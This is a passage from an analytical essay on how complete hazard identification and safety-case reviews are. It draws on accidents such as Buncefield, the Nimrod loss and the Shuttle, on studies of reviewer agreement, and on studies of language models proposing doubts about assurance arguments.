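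Paltrinieri's remedy was a procedure that adds scenarios from past accidents, near misses and specific studies. It should help with explosions like Buncefield's, but Paltrinieri acknowledges in the thesis that it cannot find an event that has never happened and that there is no information about. Even a recent accident may not be enough of a warning. In October 2009, less than four years after Buncefield, vapour clouds exploded at petrol depots in Puerto Rico and India within a week of each other. The explosion in India killed 11 people.

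### A fire hazard on the Nimrod's list

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review that reported in 2009, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

The pipe was part of a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains in a summary of the case that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay next to a fuel tank. The duct was in the original design, so the hazard was there throughout the aircraft's life.

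The team that prepared the Nimrod's safety case had identified the risk of a catastrophic fire at this duct and listed it as hazard H73. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, and nobody had assessed it properly. Because the two groups overlapped, between 40% and 70% of the list was unfinished.

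The Nimrod accident therefore belongs with those in which a team listed the hazard but nobody dealt with it. The hazard's entry was still open, so nobody had wrongly closed it. The mistake was to treat a safety case with so many gaps as adequate. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, and the work on the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

H73 would still count as a success in a tally of listed hazards. So would the hazard that remained at Taylor and colleagues' distillation unit because an action sheet was ambiguous, though Taylor and colleagues noticed that one before the plant started up.

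An unfinished entry is visible on paper, unlike a hazard that nobody has thought of. Anyone who read the Nimrod list could have counted the open hazards without knowing anything about fuel or hot pipes. So an organisation can act on this kind of miss even if it can't tell how complete its search was. In his review, Haddon-Cave complained of a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*), and closing that gap would not have required much imagination.

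### The Space Shuttle's early flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated how much of the Space Shuttle's risk people had missed. It used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous earlier flights had been. The model is a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways the crew could die, estimates the probability of each and adds them up.

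The first Space Shuttle flight turned out to have had about a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew, and the flights that led up to the loss of Challenger in January 1986 about a 1 in 10 chance. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, managers at the time thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. In one of the formal estimates, an analyst called Weatherwax put the risk at 1 in 35.

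Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, so it is useful to calculate the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights under each estimate.

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 52% |
| 1 in 10 (later analysis) | 93% |

The Challenger accident made the managers' figure very hard to believe, but it was compatible with all the other estimates. If the later estimate of 1 in 10 per flight is right, NASA had only an 8% chance of flying the first 24 missions safely. Either NASA was lucky or that estimate is somewhat too high.

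Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated what a detailed assessment would have found without the knowledge gained from Challenger and Columbia, the shuttle that broke up in 2003. They took the later risk model and changed its estimates for catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor and damage from debris during ascent, the scenarios behind the two accidents. Just before the Challenger flight, the total risk was about five times what such an assessment would have found. If the total was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50.

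The assessment would then have omitted about 80% of the risk, most of which came from two scenarios. It could have listed nearly every way to lose a shuttle and still underestimated the risk by a factor of five.

The factor of five depends on a debatable assumption. For the two scenarios, Benjamin and colleagues used present-day probabilities, which reflect the improvements NASA made after the accidents. They assume, in effect, that analysts in the 1980s would have been just as optimistic about the unimproved design. Some might have been more worried, as Weatherwax apparently was, and some less.

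The two Shuttle accidents fit best among those caused by hazards that people knew about but underestimated. Benjamin and colleagues describe both as "underappreciated" scenarios, which is different from scenarios that nobody imagined. In a review after Challenger, the National Academies describe a list of critical items whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's policy was not to fly with such items, but it could grant a waiver if someone wrote down a reason for keeping them, so a known hazard could stay in the design.

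Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely improved during the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents, but it could also rise. Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, more debris hit the shuttle and the total risk went up by about 80%. So even a list of hazards that was complete at the first flight would have needed updating.

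Other systems had similar gaps between known and actual risk. The actual risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was initially about ten times their known risk, and that of the American Atlas was about three times. The Delta rocket had hardly any gap because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. They learned about many of the hazards from Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches.

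Missed hazards explain only part of the difference between predicted and actual failures. Cross and Vesely point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments typically model a mature vehicle, after tests and early flights have removed many of the problems. Such an assessment would underestimate the chance of failure on the first flight even if it listed every hazard.

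Benjamin and colleagues' evidence from nuclear power is weaker. They count three accidents with melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, whereas an American study in 1975 had predicted one per 20,000. At the predicted rate, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. This is a reason to doubt the prediction, but the prediction was for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

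They suggest that analysts add a margin for risks they have missed. The margin would about equal the known risk for a new system with familiar technology and little time pressure. It would be four times the known risk for a project like the Shuttle, and up to nine times for one with new technology and extreme time pressure. The margin could drop to zero after about 125 flights if the failure rate had levelled off.

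These figures are rough, and most come from spaceflight. But an analyst who adds such a margin, instead of just summing the known risks, at least admits that the list of hazards is probably incomplete. The margin is an estimate of the missing risk and can't be converted into a number of missing hazards.

### Why missed hazards cause so many accidents

Even when a search finds nearly all the hazards, the few it misses can cause most of the accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards and the analysts find 95. The designers then add controls that make accidents from those 95 a hundred times less frequent. If each uncontrolled hazard causes one accident per century across the industry, the five missed hazards cause five accidents per century and the other 95 together cause 0.95. The missed hazards therefore cause 5 of the 5.95 accidents, or 84%.

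The analysts found 95% of the hazards, and without their work there would have been 100 accidents instead of about six. An investigator who looked only at the accidents might miss this and conclude that hazard identification was hopeless.

The share of accidents that come from missed hazards depends on how complete the search was and how well the controls work. If *m* is the proportion of hazards missed and the controls reduce accidents from the identified hazards by a factor of *k*, the share is *m* ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) ÷ *k*).

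| Hazards missed | Share of accidents if controls cut them tenfold | Share of accidents if controls cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

A much worse search with weaker controls could also lead to 84% of accidents coming from missed hazards. If controls made accidents from identified hazards ten times less likely, that share would mean the analysts had missed about a third of the hazards. So we can't use the share alone to work out how complete a search was.

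Better controls also make the search for hazards look worse. If the plant's controls cut accidents from identified hazards a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the total number of accidents would fall from 14.5 to 5.95, but the share from missed hazards would rise from 34% to 84%. A regulator who watched only that share would think safety was getting worse.

The same calculation applies to the Chemical Safety Board's figures. Suppose nobody had identified the hazard in nine of the 37 incidents, somebody had in the other 28, and all the hazards were equally dangerous. If controls did nothing, companies had missed 24% of their hazards. If controls cut accidents tenfold, companies had missed about 3%, and if controls cut them a hundredfold, about 0.3%. The Board's data don't show which is closest to the truth.

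Real hazards differ in how dangerous they are, and analysts may be more likely to miss the rare ones. If each of the five missed hazards caused accidents only a tenth as often, their share of accidents would fall from 84% to 34%. But the Shuttle's two scenarios show that a few underappreciated hazards can be among the worst.

General protections can control some missed hazards, and so reduce the share of accidents that those hazards cause. A sprinkler system may put out a fire that nobody predicted. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to inspect each shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and Benjamin and colleagues note that this also gave some protection against damage from small meteoroids and space debris.

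The share is still useful for deciding what to improve. In the original example, making the existing controls twice as effective would reduce accidents by only 8%, from 5.95 to about 5.5. Finding four of the five missed hazards, and controlling them as effectively as the others, would reduce accidents by two-thirds, to about two. It can therefore be worth spending a lot to find the last few hazards, even when the analysts have found 95%.

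### Looking for a hazard after it has exploded

Unlike the original analysts, investigators know which hazard to look for. People tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias affects how harshly investigators judge an analysis and how they classify what went wrong.

Suppose the teams at 1,000 plants each dismissed 300 scenarios as not credible, and were right in the sense that each scenario has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. We would still expect about three of these scenarios to happen every year across the industry. Each time, investigators would find the scenario on the team's worksheet, marked as not credible. The team would look careless, even though its other 299 dismissals might look sensible.

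This only partly defends the teams. Each plant would have a 0.3% chance a year of an accident that its team had recorded as not credible, which may be more than the company or its neighbours would accept. A team that dismisses scenarios one at a time can easily overlook their combined probability.

Hindsight can also make it look as if somebody must have known about a hazard. A large organisation produces thousands of memos, and an investigator who searches them for one hazard will often find someone who mentioned it. This moves accidents from the category "nobody thought of it" to "someone dismissed it". Poor records have the opposite effect, because a hazard that a team rejected without writing anything down looks like one it never considered.

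The Board's finding that the literature described over 90% of the hazards needs similar caution, because it shows that the information existed but not how easily a company could have found it. Looking up a reaction is easy once an accident has identified it, but beforehand the company would have had to consider many combinations of chemicals at many temperatures and decide which to worry about.

In 1988, *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, criticized people for treating the shuttle as if it could not fail before the Challenger accident and treating its failure as inevitable afterwards. Even if the risk was 1 in 10, as the later analysis suggests, nine out of ten such flights would have returned safely.

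Some reasons for concern were visible without hindsight. The four earlier explosions after tanks were overfilled were on record before Buncefield, and the open entries were on the Nimrod's list before the fire. An investigator can partly correct for hindsight by asking what someone with the same documents should have done before the accident, and by checking how the team treated other hazards with similar warnings.

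### What accidents do establish

A single accident can disprove a claim that a hazard analysis is complete, whatever share of accidents it represents. The analysis must have been done before the accident and have omitted or wrongly dismissed a hazard that matters. Buncefield and Toulouse meet these conditions. Both sites had the safety reports required by law, and at Buncefield the authorities agreed with the operator that the explosion was not credible. Analyses that people accepted as adequate have therefore missed hazards that matter.

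Much less evidence supports the claim that accidents often arise from hazards *nobody* had identified. Only one of the Board's 37 incidents involved a previously unknown hazard. Explosions like those at Buncefield and Toulouse had happened before, and the Nimrod's fire hazard was already on the hazard list. The BP Amoco accident comes closest, because the company did not know about the reaction, but someone who knew more about the chemistry might have predicted it.

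The evidence better supports the broader claim that serious accidents often involve hazards that the analysis did not deal with properly. To prevent such accidents, companies need to look for information outside their own team, as BP Amoco and the Buncefield operator could have done. They also need to check the reasons for dismissing a hazard and follow up the hazards they have listed, since a longer brainstorming session would not have saved the crew of the Nimrod.

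## How well reviewers find flaws in safety analyses and arguments

It is a reviewer's job to check why a team dismissed a hazard, or whether anyone followed it up. Researchers have tested reviewers far less than they have tested hazard analysts. Two studies of doubts about safety arguments come closest to the hazard studies. In one, two people read the same three arguments, and the other was a user study with eight practitioners.

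### Auditing how a team searched

A reviewer who has no time to repeat a hazard analysis can still check how the team carried it out. Rouhiainen's thesis, *The quality assessment of safety analysis* (1990), developed a checklist for such reviews, later called QUASA. Rouhiainen tested it much as Suokas had tested hazard searches. Assessors independently audited the same analysis, to see whether the result depended on who did the audit. Rouhiainen also compared the deficiencies they found with critical incidents in the analysed activity and with descriptions of accidents. The consequences of the incidents determined how important each deficiency was.

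The thesis concludes only that the checklist can reveal deficiencies. Its abstract gives neither the assessors' rate of agreement nor the share of known deficiencies they found. Rouhiainen also cautions that, because time and resources were short, the results should serve only as a basis for further research. In *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen (1993) later applied QUASA to four safety analyses and identified some typical problems in how teams work, though four is a small sample for judging what is typical.

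Some of the omissions described earlier suggest that an audit of this kind can give good reason to distrust a hazard list, but less reason to trust one. At the Danish distillation unit, an auditor who knew nothing about methanol could have found out that the HAZOP team lacked the operating procedures, and predicted that it would overlook errors with valves. An auditor would have found it harder to fault the hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses, because they had suitable members and an accurate flowchart.

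A more recent checklist from the Society for Risk Analysis has 76 questions. According to *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality*, a working group compiled them from its knowledge of risk science and from shortcomings its members had seen in practice. Reviewers who use the checklist will probably catch familiar mistakes, but an analysis can also go wrong in a way that nobody in the group had come across.

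### Two reviewers and three arguments

A safety argument can fail even when the hazard analysis behind it is sound, because the reasoning may not support the conclusion. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers separately read each argument, marked any step that seemed wrong and noted why.

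The first argument supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, which was supposed to meet its safety requirements for ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument for the safety of European airspace as a whole.

| Safety argument | Reviewer A's flaws | Reviewer B's flaws | Found by both | Found by either | Overlap |
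|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 | 18% |

The number of shared flaws can be calculated from the other counts. Reviewer A originally had a third entry for the waste store, but the reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was valid.

The 18% overlap is close to the 20% for the two hospital teams, but the reviewers counted repeated flaws differently. The aircraft separation argument used one bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked it four times and then ignored it. If those repeats count as one flaw, reviewer A found 12 flaws in this argument and reviewer B found four, with only one in common. The overlap drops to 7% for this argument and to 16% for all three. Reviewer B had looked slightly more thorough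 only because the repeats were counted separately.

Many of the flaws were easy to skim past. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the flight crews' training was well designed. Three of the four supporting statements were only that someone had specified some aspect of the training, which doesn't show that the specification was good.

Both reviewers noticed the main gap in the airspace arguments. The arguments based the safety of the whole on the safety of the parts, and did not cover what could go wrong when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The reviewers agreed much less about unclear language. In the aircraft separation argument, each found two ambiguous passages, with none in common. This is a little like the ammonia store, where the teams agreed on the major accidents but differed on the details.

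Greenwell and colleagues wanted to collect as many flaws as possible, not to measure how consistent reviewers are. They suggest that reviewer A found a greater variety because that reviewer had more experience with logic. They also chose arguments that people without expert knowledge of aviation or nuclear waste could analyse. The study therefore provides little evidence about doubts that require such knowledge, such as whether a test was realistic or whether a component fails more often than assumed. Two specialists might agree more than these reviewers did, or they might agree less because each concentrated on the part of the system they knew best.

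One fallacy in their taxonomy, "arguing from ignorance", bears directly on completeness. An argument commits it by treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for the claim. Their example is an argument that all credible hazards have been identified because nobody has evidence of any others. They make an exception for an argument that cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence. One careful reader's search is not enough, because reviewer B read the whole waste store argument and found nothing wrong, while reviewer A found two flaws in it.

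### Planting flaws on purpose

If researchers plant flaws in an argument before anyone reviews it, they know at least some of the flaws that reviewers should find. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would review arguments containing randomly inserted fallacies. Some reviewers would use the taxonomy and others would not, to test whether it helped. The 2006 paper describes the plan but has no results.

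Suppose researchers plant ten flaws in an argument, and a reviewer finds six of them, plus 12 that were already there. If the original flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the argument had about 20 flaws of its own (12 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewer missed about eight of them.

The assumption is doubtful, for the same reason as in capture-recapture. Someone who breaks a sound argument on purpose may leave a visible sign, such as a premise that doesn't fit the sentences around it. The original flaws have already got past the author's own checks, so they are probably harder to spot. Researchers also can't plant a doubt they haven't thought of. Seeded trials would be good for comparing reviewers or testing a taxonomy, but they would probably overstate how much reviewers find in a real safety case.

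### When practitioners stop

People who use eliminative argumentation know that their lists of doubts may be incomplete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant doubts. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, write that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" Answering it takes a further argument that the possibility of having overlooked one is slight at most.

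Their example is a doubt about whether an FMEA found every way a component can fail. They suggest that using experienced people and a systematic method could give some confidence that it did, and that any remaining doubt should be recorded as a risk. This is sensible, but the hazard studies give reason to keep that confidence fairly low, since neither experience nor a systematic method reliably led to complete lists.

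Diemert and colleagues rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and raise the rating as evidence comes in. If someone doubts that a sorting routine is free of defects, for instance, code inspection and testing together would give moderate confidence, and a formal proof would raise it to high. This works because engineers know what kind of evidence would settle the doubt. Nothing equivalent to a formal proof can settle the doubt that they have overlooked something. Someone still has to judge how much remaining doubt is tolerable, and Diemert and colleagues say that how to combine different degrees of confidence is still being researched.

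Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set a stricter standard, under which people must be confident both that the main claim is true and that they have not overlooked any doubt that would change their minds. A reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to the safety case, which then can't count as finished until someone has dealt with it. This requirement doesn't show the team how to resolve the doubt, and the paper leaves methods of searching for doubts to a separate document.

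Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields, and concluded that people search for doubts in an ad hoc way and document the results poorly. They propose a card for each doubt that records, among other things, how someone found it, what expertise that person had and why the team accepted or dismissed it. An outsider could then judge whether the search was systematic or opportunistic. They have tried the cards on two systems and left user studies for later. The cards should make it easier to challenge a bad dismissal, but they don't record doubts that nobody thought of.

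Reviewers from outside the project can have trouble even working out what the argument is. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search all of this for the argument, and some end up commenting mainly on its presentation. The people who wrote the safety case may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. So an organisation that chooses reviewers for their independence may have to accept that they understand less of what they read.

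### The collider's safety case

The most detailed report of a search for doubts is *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025). It describes how a doctoral student and three engineers from a safety consultancy used public documents to build an argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, from its own beams. The work took about three months, and the argument contained 506 claims, doubts, pieces of evidence and other elements.

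Experts at CERN then confirmed every doubt the team had raised and added only a few more. Viger and colleagues conclude that eliminative argumentation has high precision (the share of listed doubts that are valid) and high recall (the share of all valid doubts that are listed).

The experts' confirmation supports the claim about precision, but it is much weaker evidence about recall. As in most reports from practitioners, there was no control group, and the experts were commenting on an existing list. Readers who have just agreed with a long list of doubts may not have the energy to look for more. Suppose the team had listed 100 valid doubts and the experts added five. Recall would appear to be 95% (100 ÷ 105). If the experts had instead searched on their own and found 60 doubts, 40 of them on the team's list, the capture-recapture estimate would be 150 doubts in total (100 × 60 ÷ 40), and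 recall would be 67%.

The experts also knew the system much better than the team did, so they may have been able to think of doubts that no one would get from reading public documents. It is mildly encouraging that they added so few. But they presumably shared the assumptions CERN had built the system on, and the consultancy had carried out audits for CERN between 2009 and 2012, so the two groups were not entirely independent.

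### Doubts from language models

Much of the recent research uses language models, which can propose doubts much faster than people can. An early test, *CoDefeater* (2024), compared doubts from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, with two expert lists, one of 103 doubts and one of 20. The model fully matched more than half of the experts' doubts and missed fewer than 15%. The rest were partial matches, so its score is little more than 50% if only full matches count, and over 85% if partial matches count too.

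GPT-3.5 also proposed five valid doubts that the experts had not listed, but it had trouble with the arguments' unstated assumptions. This is a serious weakness because people are also likely to overlook them. The researchers used one version of the model and did not test how much the doubts it proposed varied between runs.

In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave a later model nine fragments of safety arguments, for which people had already listed 20 doubts (two of them identically worded). They varied whether the model had an example to follow and whether it had background information about the system. A program measured how similar in meaning the model's doubts were to the reference doubts, with 1 as the highest score. Two assessors rated how reasonable the model's doubts were, from 1 (totally reasonable)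 to 5 (unreasonable).

| What the model had | Similarity in meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| An example | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background information | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.60 | 3.89 |

Adding an example hardly changed the similarity score but improved the rating from nearly unreasonable to moderately reasonable. Similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a doubt is useful, as they were for HAZOP worksheets written by language models. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues also fixed the model's random seed to make its output as repeatable as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second run might add.

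In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) generated 171 doubts about two industrial safety cases, one for the collider and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of each case confirmed that 25% of the doubts, or about 43, were reasonable or pointed to errors in the argument. They had to read about 130 other doubts to find these, but 43 useful doubts is still a good result for so little effort, because the developers had already worked on these arguments.

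*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a presentation of the same line of work, also reports on eight practitioners who used a language model while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the doubts it generated to their arguments and found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the doubts came only from people and about 30% only from the model.

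If both percentages are shares of all the doubts in the study, people and the model both found the other 47%, so people found 70% of the total and the model found 77%. An overlap of 47% is higher than in most comparisons of hazard lists, but the searches may not have been independent, since the practitioners were using the model as they worked. Viger also doesn't explain how the doubts were matched. Still, this is the closest recent work comes to two matched searches for doubts, and it suggests that neither people nor the model would have been enough alone.

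Viger argues that using a model for this task is fairly safe because a made-up doubt leads to too much caution, whereas a made-up reassurance could lead to an accident. This is right about any single doubt, but a long list of weak ones can also do harm. Engineers who have just rejected 20 silly doubts may reject the next one too quickly, and they may stop searching for themselves because the model's list looks thorough. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that we don't know how well people supervise.

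Language models can also review a whole argument. Yu and colleagues had four models do this, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1. The models described some real problems, but made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which measures how many flaws a review missed.

### Experts disagree about which doubts are good

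Someone has to decide which doubts deserve attention, whether they come from people or models. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined how two experts had rated the doubts about the collider and the cruise control. Each doubt had three parts: what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. The experts scored each part 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable.

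Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, with the lowest for why the cruise control doubts mattered. There, the two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 doubts (56%), and chance alone would have produced about 57%. One expert gave top marks to 55 of the doubts and the other to 50, so they agreed that most of the doubts were good but did not agree on which were weak.

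By contrast, *CoDefeater* reported a kappa of 0.81 for its ratings. It is probably easier to decide whether two doubts match than whether a doubt is valid. A count of valid doubts can therefore depend on who judges them. If a model's list contains 50 doubts that the experts left out, one judge may call 30 of them valid and another 15.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the doubts that both experts had rated the same, and its ratings matched each expert's better than the experts' ratings matched each other. Such a program could make ratings more uniform, but it learned from the cases that were easiest to agree on. It also learned which doubts experts tend to approve of, and these may not be the ones that would reveal a fault in the system.

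### Agreement with an expert list

Most tests of language models use an expert list as the correct answer. Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and safety arguments, and found that six had tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or doubts that people had written. They object that such tests don't show a model would be effective on a real safety case. The examples were small and were published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have repeated answers from its training data.

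Even when a model has never seen the experts' list, scoring it against that list also fails to measure what share of all the valid doubts it found. Suppose an argument has 100 valid doubts and the experts listed 40. A model that finds 30 of those 40, plus ten valid doubts that the experts overlooked, scores 75%, although it has found only 40% of the total. Its score would be the same if the argument had 60 valid doubts or 600. The score also gives no credit for doubts the experts missed, so a model would score 100% for reproducing their list and zero for finding 40 other valid doubts, which would double the number known.

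The score therefore measures agreement with the experts, which is useful to a company that wants to know whether a model could replace a routine review. If the company wants to find what its experts have missed, the five new doubts in *CoDefeater* are more informative than the share of old ones that the model recovered.

The evidence also comes from fewer arguments than the number of studies suggests. The larger list in *CoDefeater*, eight of the nine fragments that Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues used and one of the two cases behind the 171 doubts all come from the argument for the collider. If that argument is unusually clear or its doubts unusually easy to guess, all these results will be too favourable. Newer models would almost certainly do better, but a higher score against the same list would not show how many doubts the list is missing.

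Graydon and Lehman also question what researchers should compare the models with. If a model mainly reproduces common patterns of doubt, people with a good checklist of those patterns might do just as well, which a comparison with unaided experts would not show.

### Separate teams searching one argument

The most useful experiment here would be to have several independent teams search one complete safety argument for doubts and then to match their lists, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest study with human reviewers, by Greenwell and colleagues, had only two, neither of whom took part as an expert on the systems.

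The problems with the hazard studies suggest how to run this study. Each team would need at least one person who knows the type of system, and should finish its list before seeing anyone else's. Two judges who don't know which team wrote which entry should match the lists separately, and count a repeated flaw once. The system's engineers could then decide which doubts are valid, again without knowing where they came from. Some teams could have a checklist, and the researchers could run a language model several times and treat each run as another list. If the researchers published the full lists, readers could check the matching and see what the second, third and fourth searches added.

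Finding a suitable argument is probably the main obstacle, because many companies keep their safety cases confidential. The collider's argument is public, and CERN's engineers have been willing to judge doubts about it. But the existing doubts are public too, so the researchers would have to remove them and exclude anyone who had read them. The doubts may also be in language models' training data. A new, unpublished argument would be better, and a large project should be able to afford to build one. The collider's argument took four people about three months, for a protection system that cost roughly $200 million.

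## What carries over from hazards to doubts

Until several teams search the same safety argument for doubts, most of what we can say about how complete such searches are has to come from the hazard studies. Two arguments connect hazards with doubts. The inclusion argument is that a missed hazard is itself a missed doubt. The argument by analogy is that people search for doubts in much the same way as they search for hazards, so they probably miss things for the same reasons. The analogy is less certain, but it also covers doubts that don't involve an unlisted hazard.

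### A missed hazard is a missed doubt

In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting doubt, one that contradicts the claim that a system is safe. This is slightly too strong, because a safe system can contain hazards that its designers have controlled. But a hazard that nobody has thought of is a reason the claim might be false, at least until someone shows that the existing protection deals with it. If the tank can overflow through a cross-connection that is not on the hazard list, then "liquid may enter through a cross-connection" is also missing from the doubts about the tank's safety.

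Every hazard that matters corresponds to a doubt about the claim that the system is safe. A search that found every doubt would therefore find every such hazard, so if the hazard list is incomplete, the list of doubts is too. This holds however good the reviewers are at logic and however they search for doubts.

The inclusion argument shows only that a team that has missed some hazards has also missed some doubts. The percentages it finds can differ. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, and there are another 60 doubts about the evidence and reasoning in its safety argument. A team that found 30 of the hazards and all 60 of the other doubts would have found 75% of the hazards but 90% of all 100 doubts.

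Reviewers can also find hazards that the original team missed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some doubts may reveal hazards nobody had considered. Only hazards still missing when the reviewers finish count as gaps in their list. But reviewers who find missed hazards are acting as a second hazard team, so the evidence about such teams applies directly to them.

The inclusion argument also depends on what the safety case claims. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, remarks that the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 Max crashes met its requirements, as far as anyone knows, and that the flaws were in the requirements. The hazard behind the crashes was therefore an excellent reason to doubt that the aircraft was safe, but not a reason to doubt that the software met its requirements. A supplier can avoid the inclusion argument by claiming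 only that the software meets its requirements, but someone still has to claim that the aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

### One doubt that covers everything

However, a list of doubts can include a general entry, such as "the team missed a hazard". This entry covers the cross-connection and every other unlisted hazard without naming them, so a list of doubts that includes it could be complete even if the hazard list is not. The keypad argument contained a similar entry, which was that people might not have identified every relevant design error.

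Completeness is too easy to achieve if it only requires a list of doubts to cover every possible doubt. A team could meet that requirement with the single entry "the system may be unsafe for some reason", without searching thoroughly.

In eliminative argumentation, people list doubts in order to remove them. An engineer can remove the doubt about the cross-connection by checking the pipes. If the doubt is that the team missed a hazard, there is nothing in the plant to check, so removing it takes evidence about who did the search, how they did it, and how much such searches usually miss. The studies of reliability, coverage and validity provide evidence of this kind. Recording the problem as a general entry is more honest, but the team still needs the same evidence to deal with it.

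A team could also accept the general doubt. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) allows such residual doubts if people judge the risk, defined as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost, to be insignificant. To judge the risk from missed hazards, the team would need some idea of how many it had missed and how bad they were, so it would again have to turn to the hazard studies. The accident record is not very reassuring, because a few missed hazards can cause most of the accidents.

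### "These are the only hazards"

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, has a neat way to bring the problem into the open. Where an argument goes from "we have dealt with each hazard on our list" to "we have dealt with all the hazards", Rushby adds a line to fill the gap:

1. The designers have eliminated or adequately controlled each of hazards 1 to *n*.
2. Hazards 1 to *n* are the only hazards.
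3. Therefore, the designers have eliminated or adequately controlled all the hazards.

The argument is now deductive, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Any doubt about completeness becomes a doubt about line 2. Rushby says reviewers should judge this line by the hazard analysis method used, how diligently the team applied it, and how well the method has worked in the past.

Rushby insists that this is not a trick. Reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which helps because nobody can hold a large safety case in their head. If the authors leave the gap in the reasoning, they admit that something may be missing without saying how much, and there is no standard for deciding when the gap is small enough. The added line also makes the authors state something they might otherwise leave readers to assume. This is an improvement, but it doesn't make line 2 any more likely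 to be true.

Historical effectiveness seems to count against line 2. Taken literally, the line means that the search missed nothing, and few of the searches in the hazard studies achieved that. At most about 7% of the construction method statements were complete, and even the careful analysis of the Danish distillation unit missed hazards that emerged during commissioning. A reviewer who applied Rushby's tests strictly would probably have to reject line 2 in most safety cases.

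Bloomfield and Rushby appear to ask for less. They suggest that evidence that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method might be enough to support the claim that it has identified all the hazards. They do not mention historical effectiveness there, although it is probably the most informative of the three tests.

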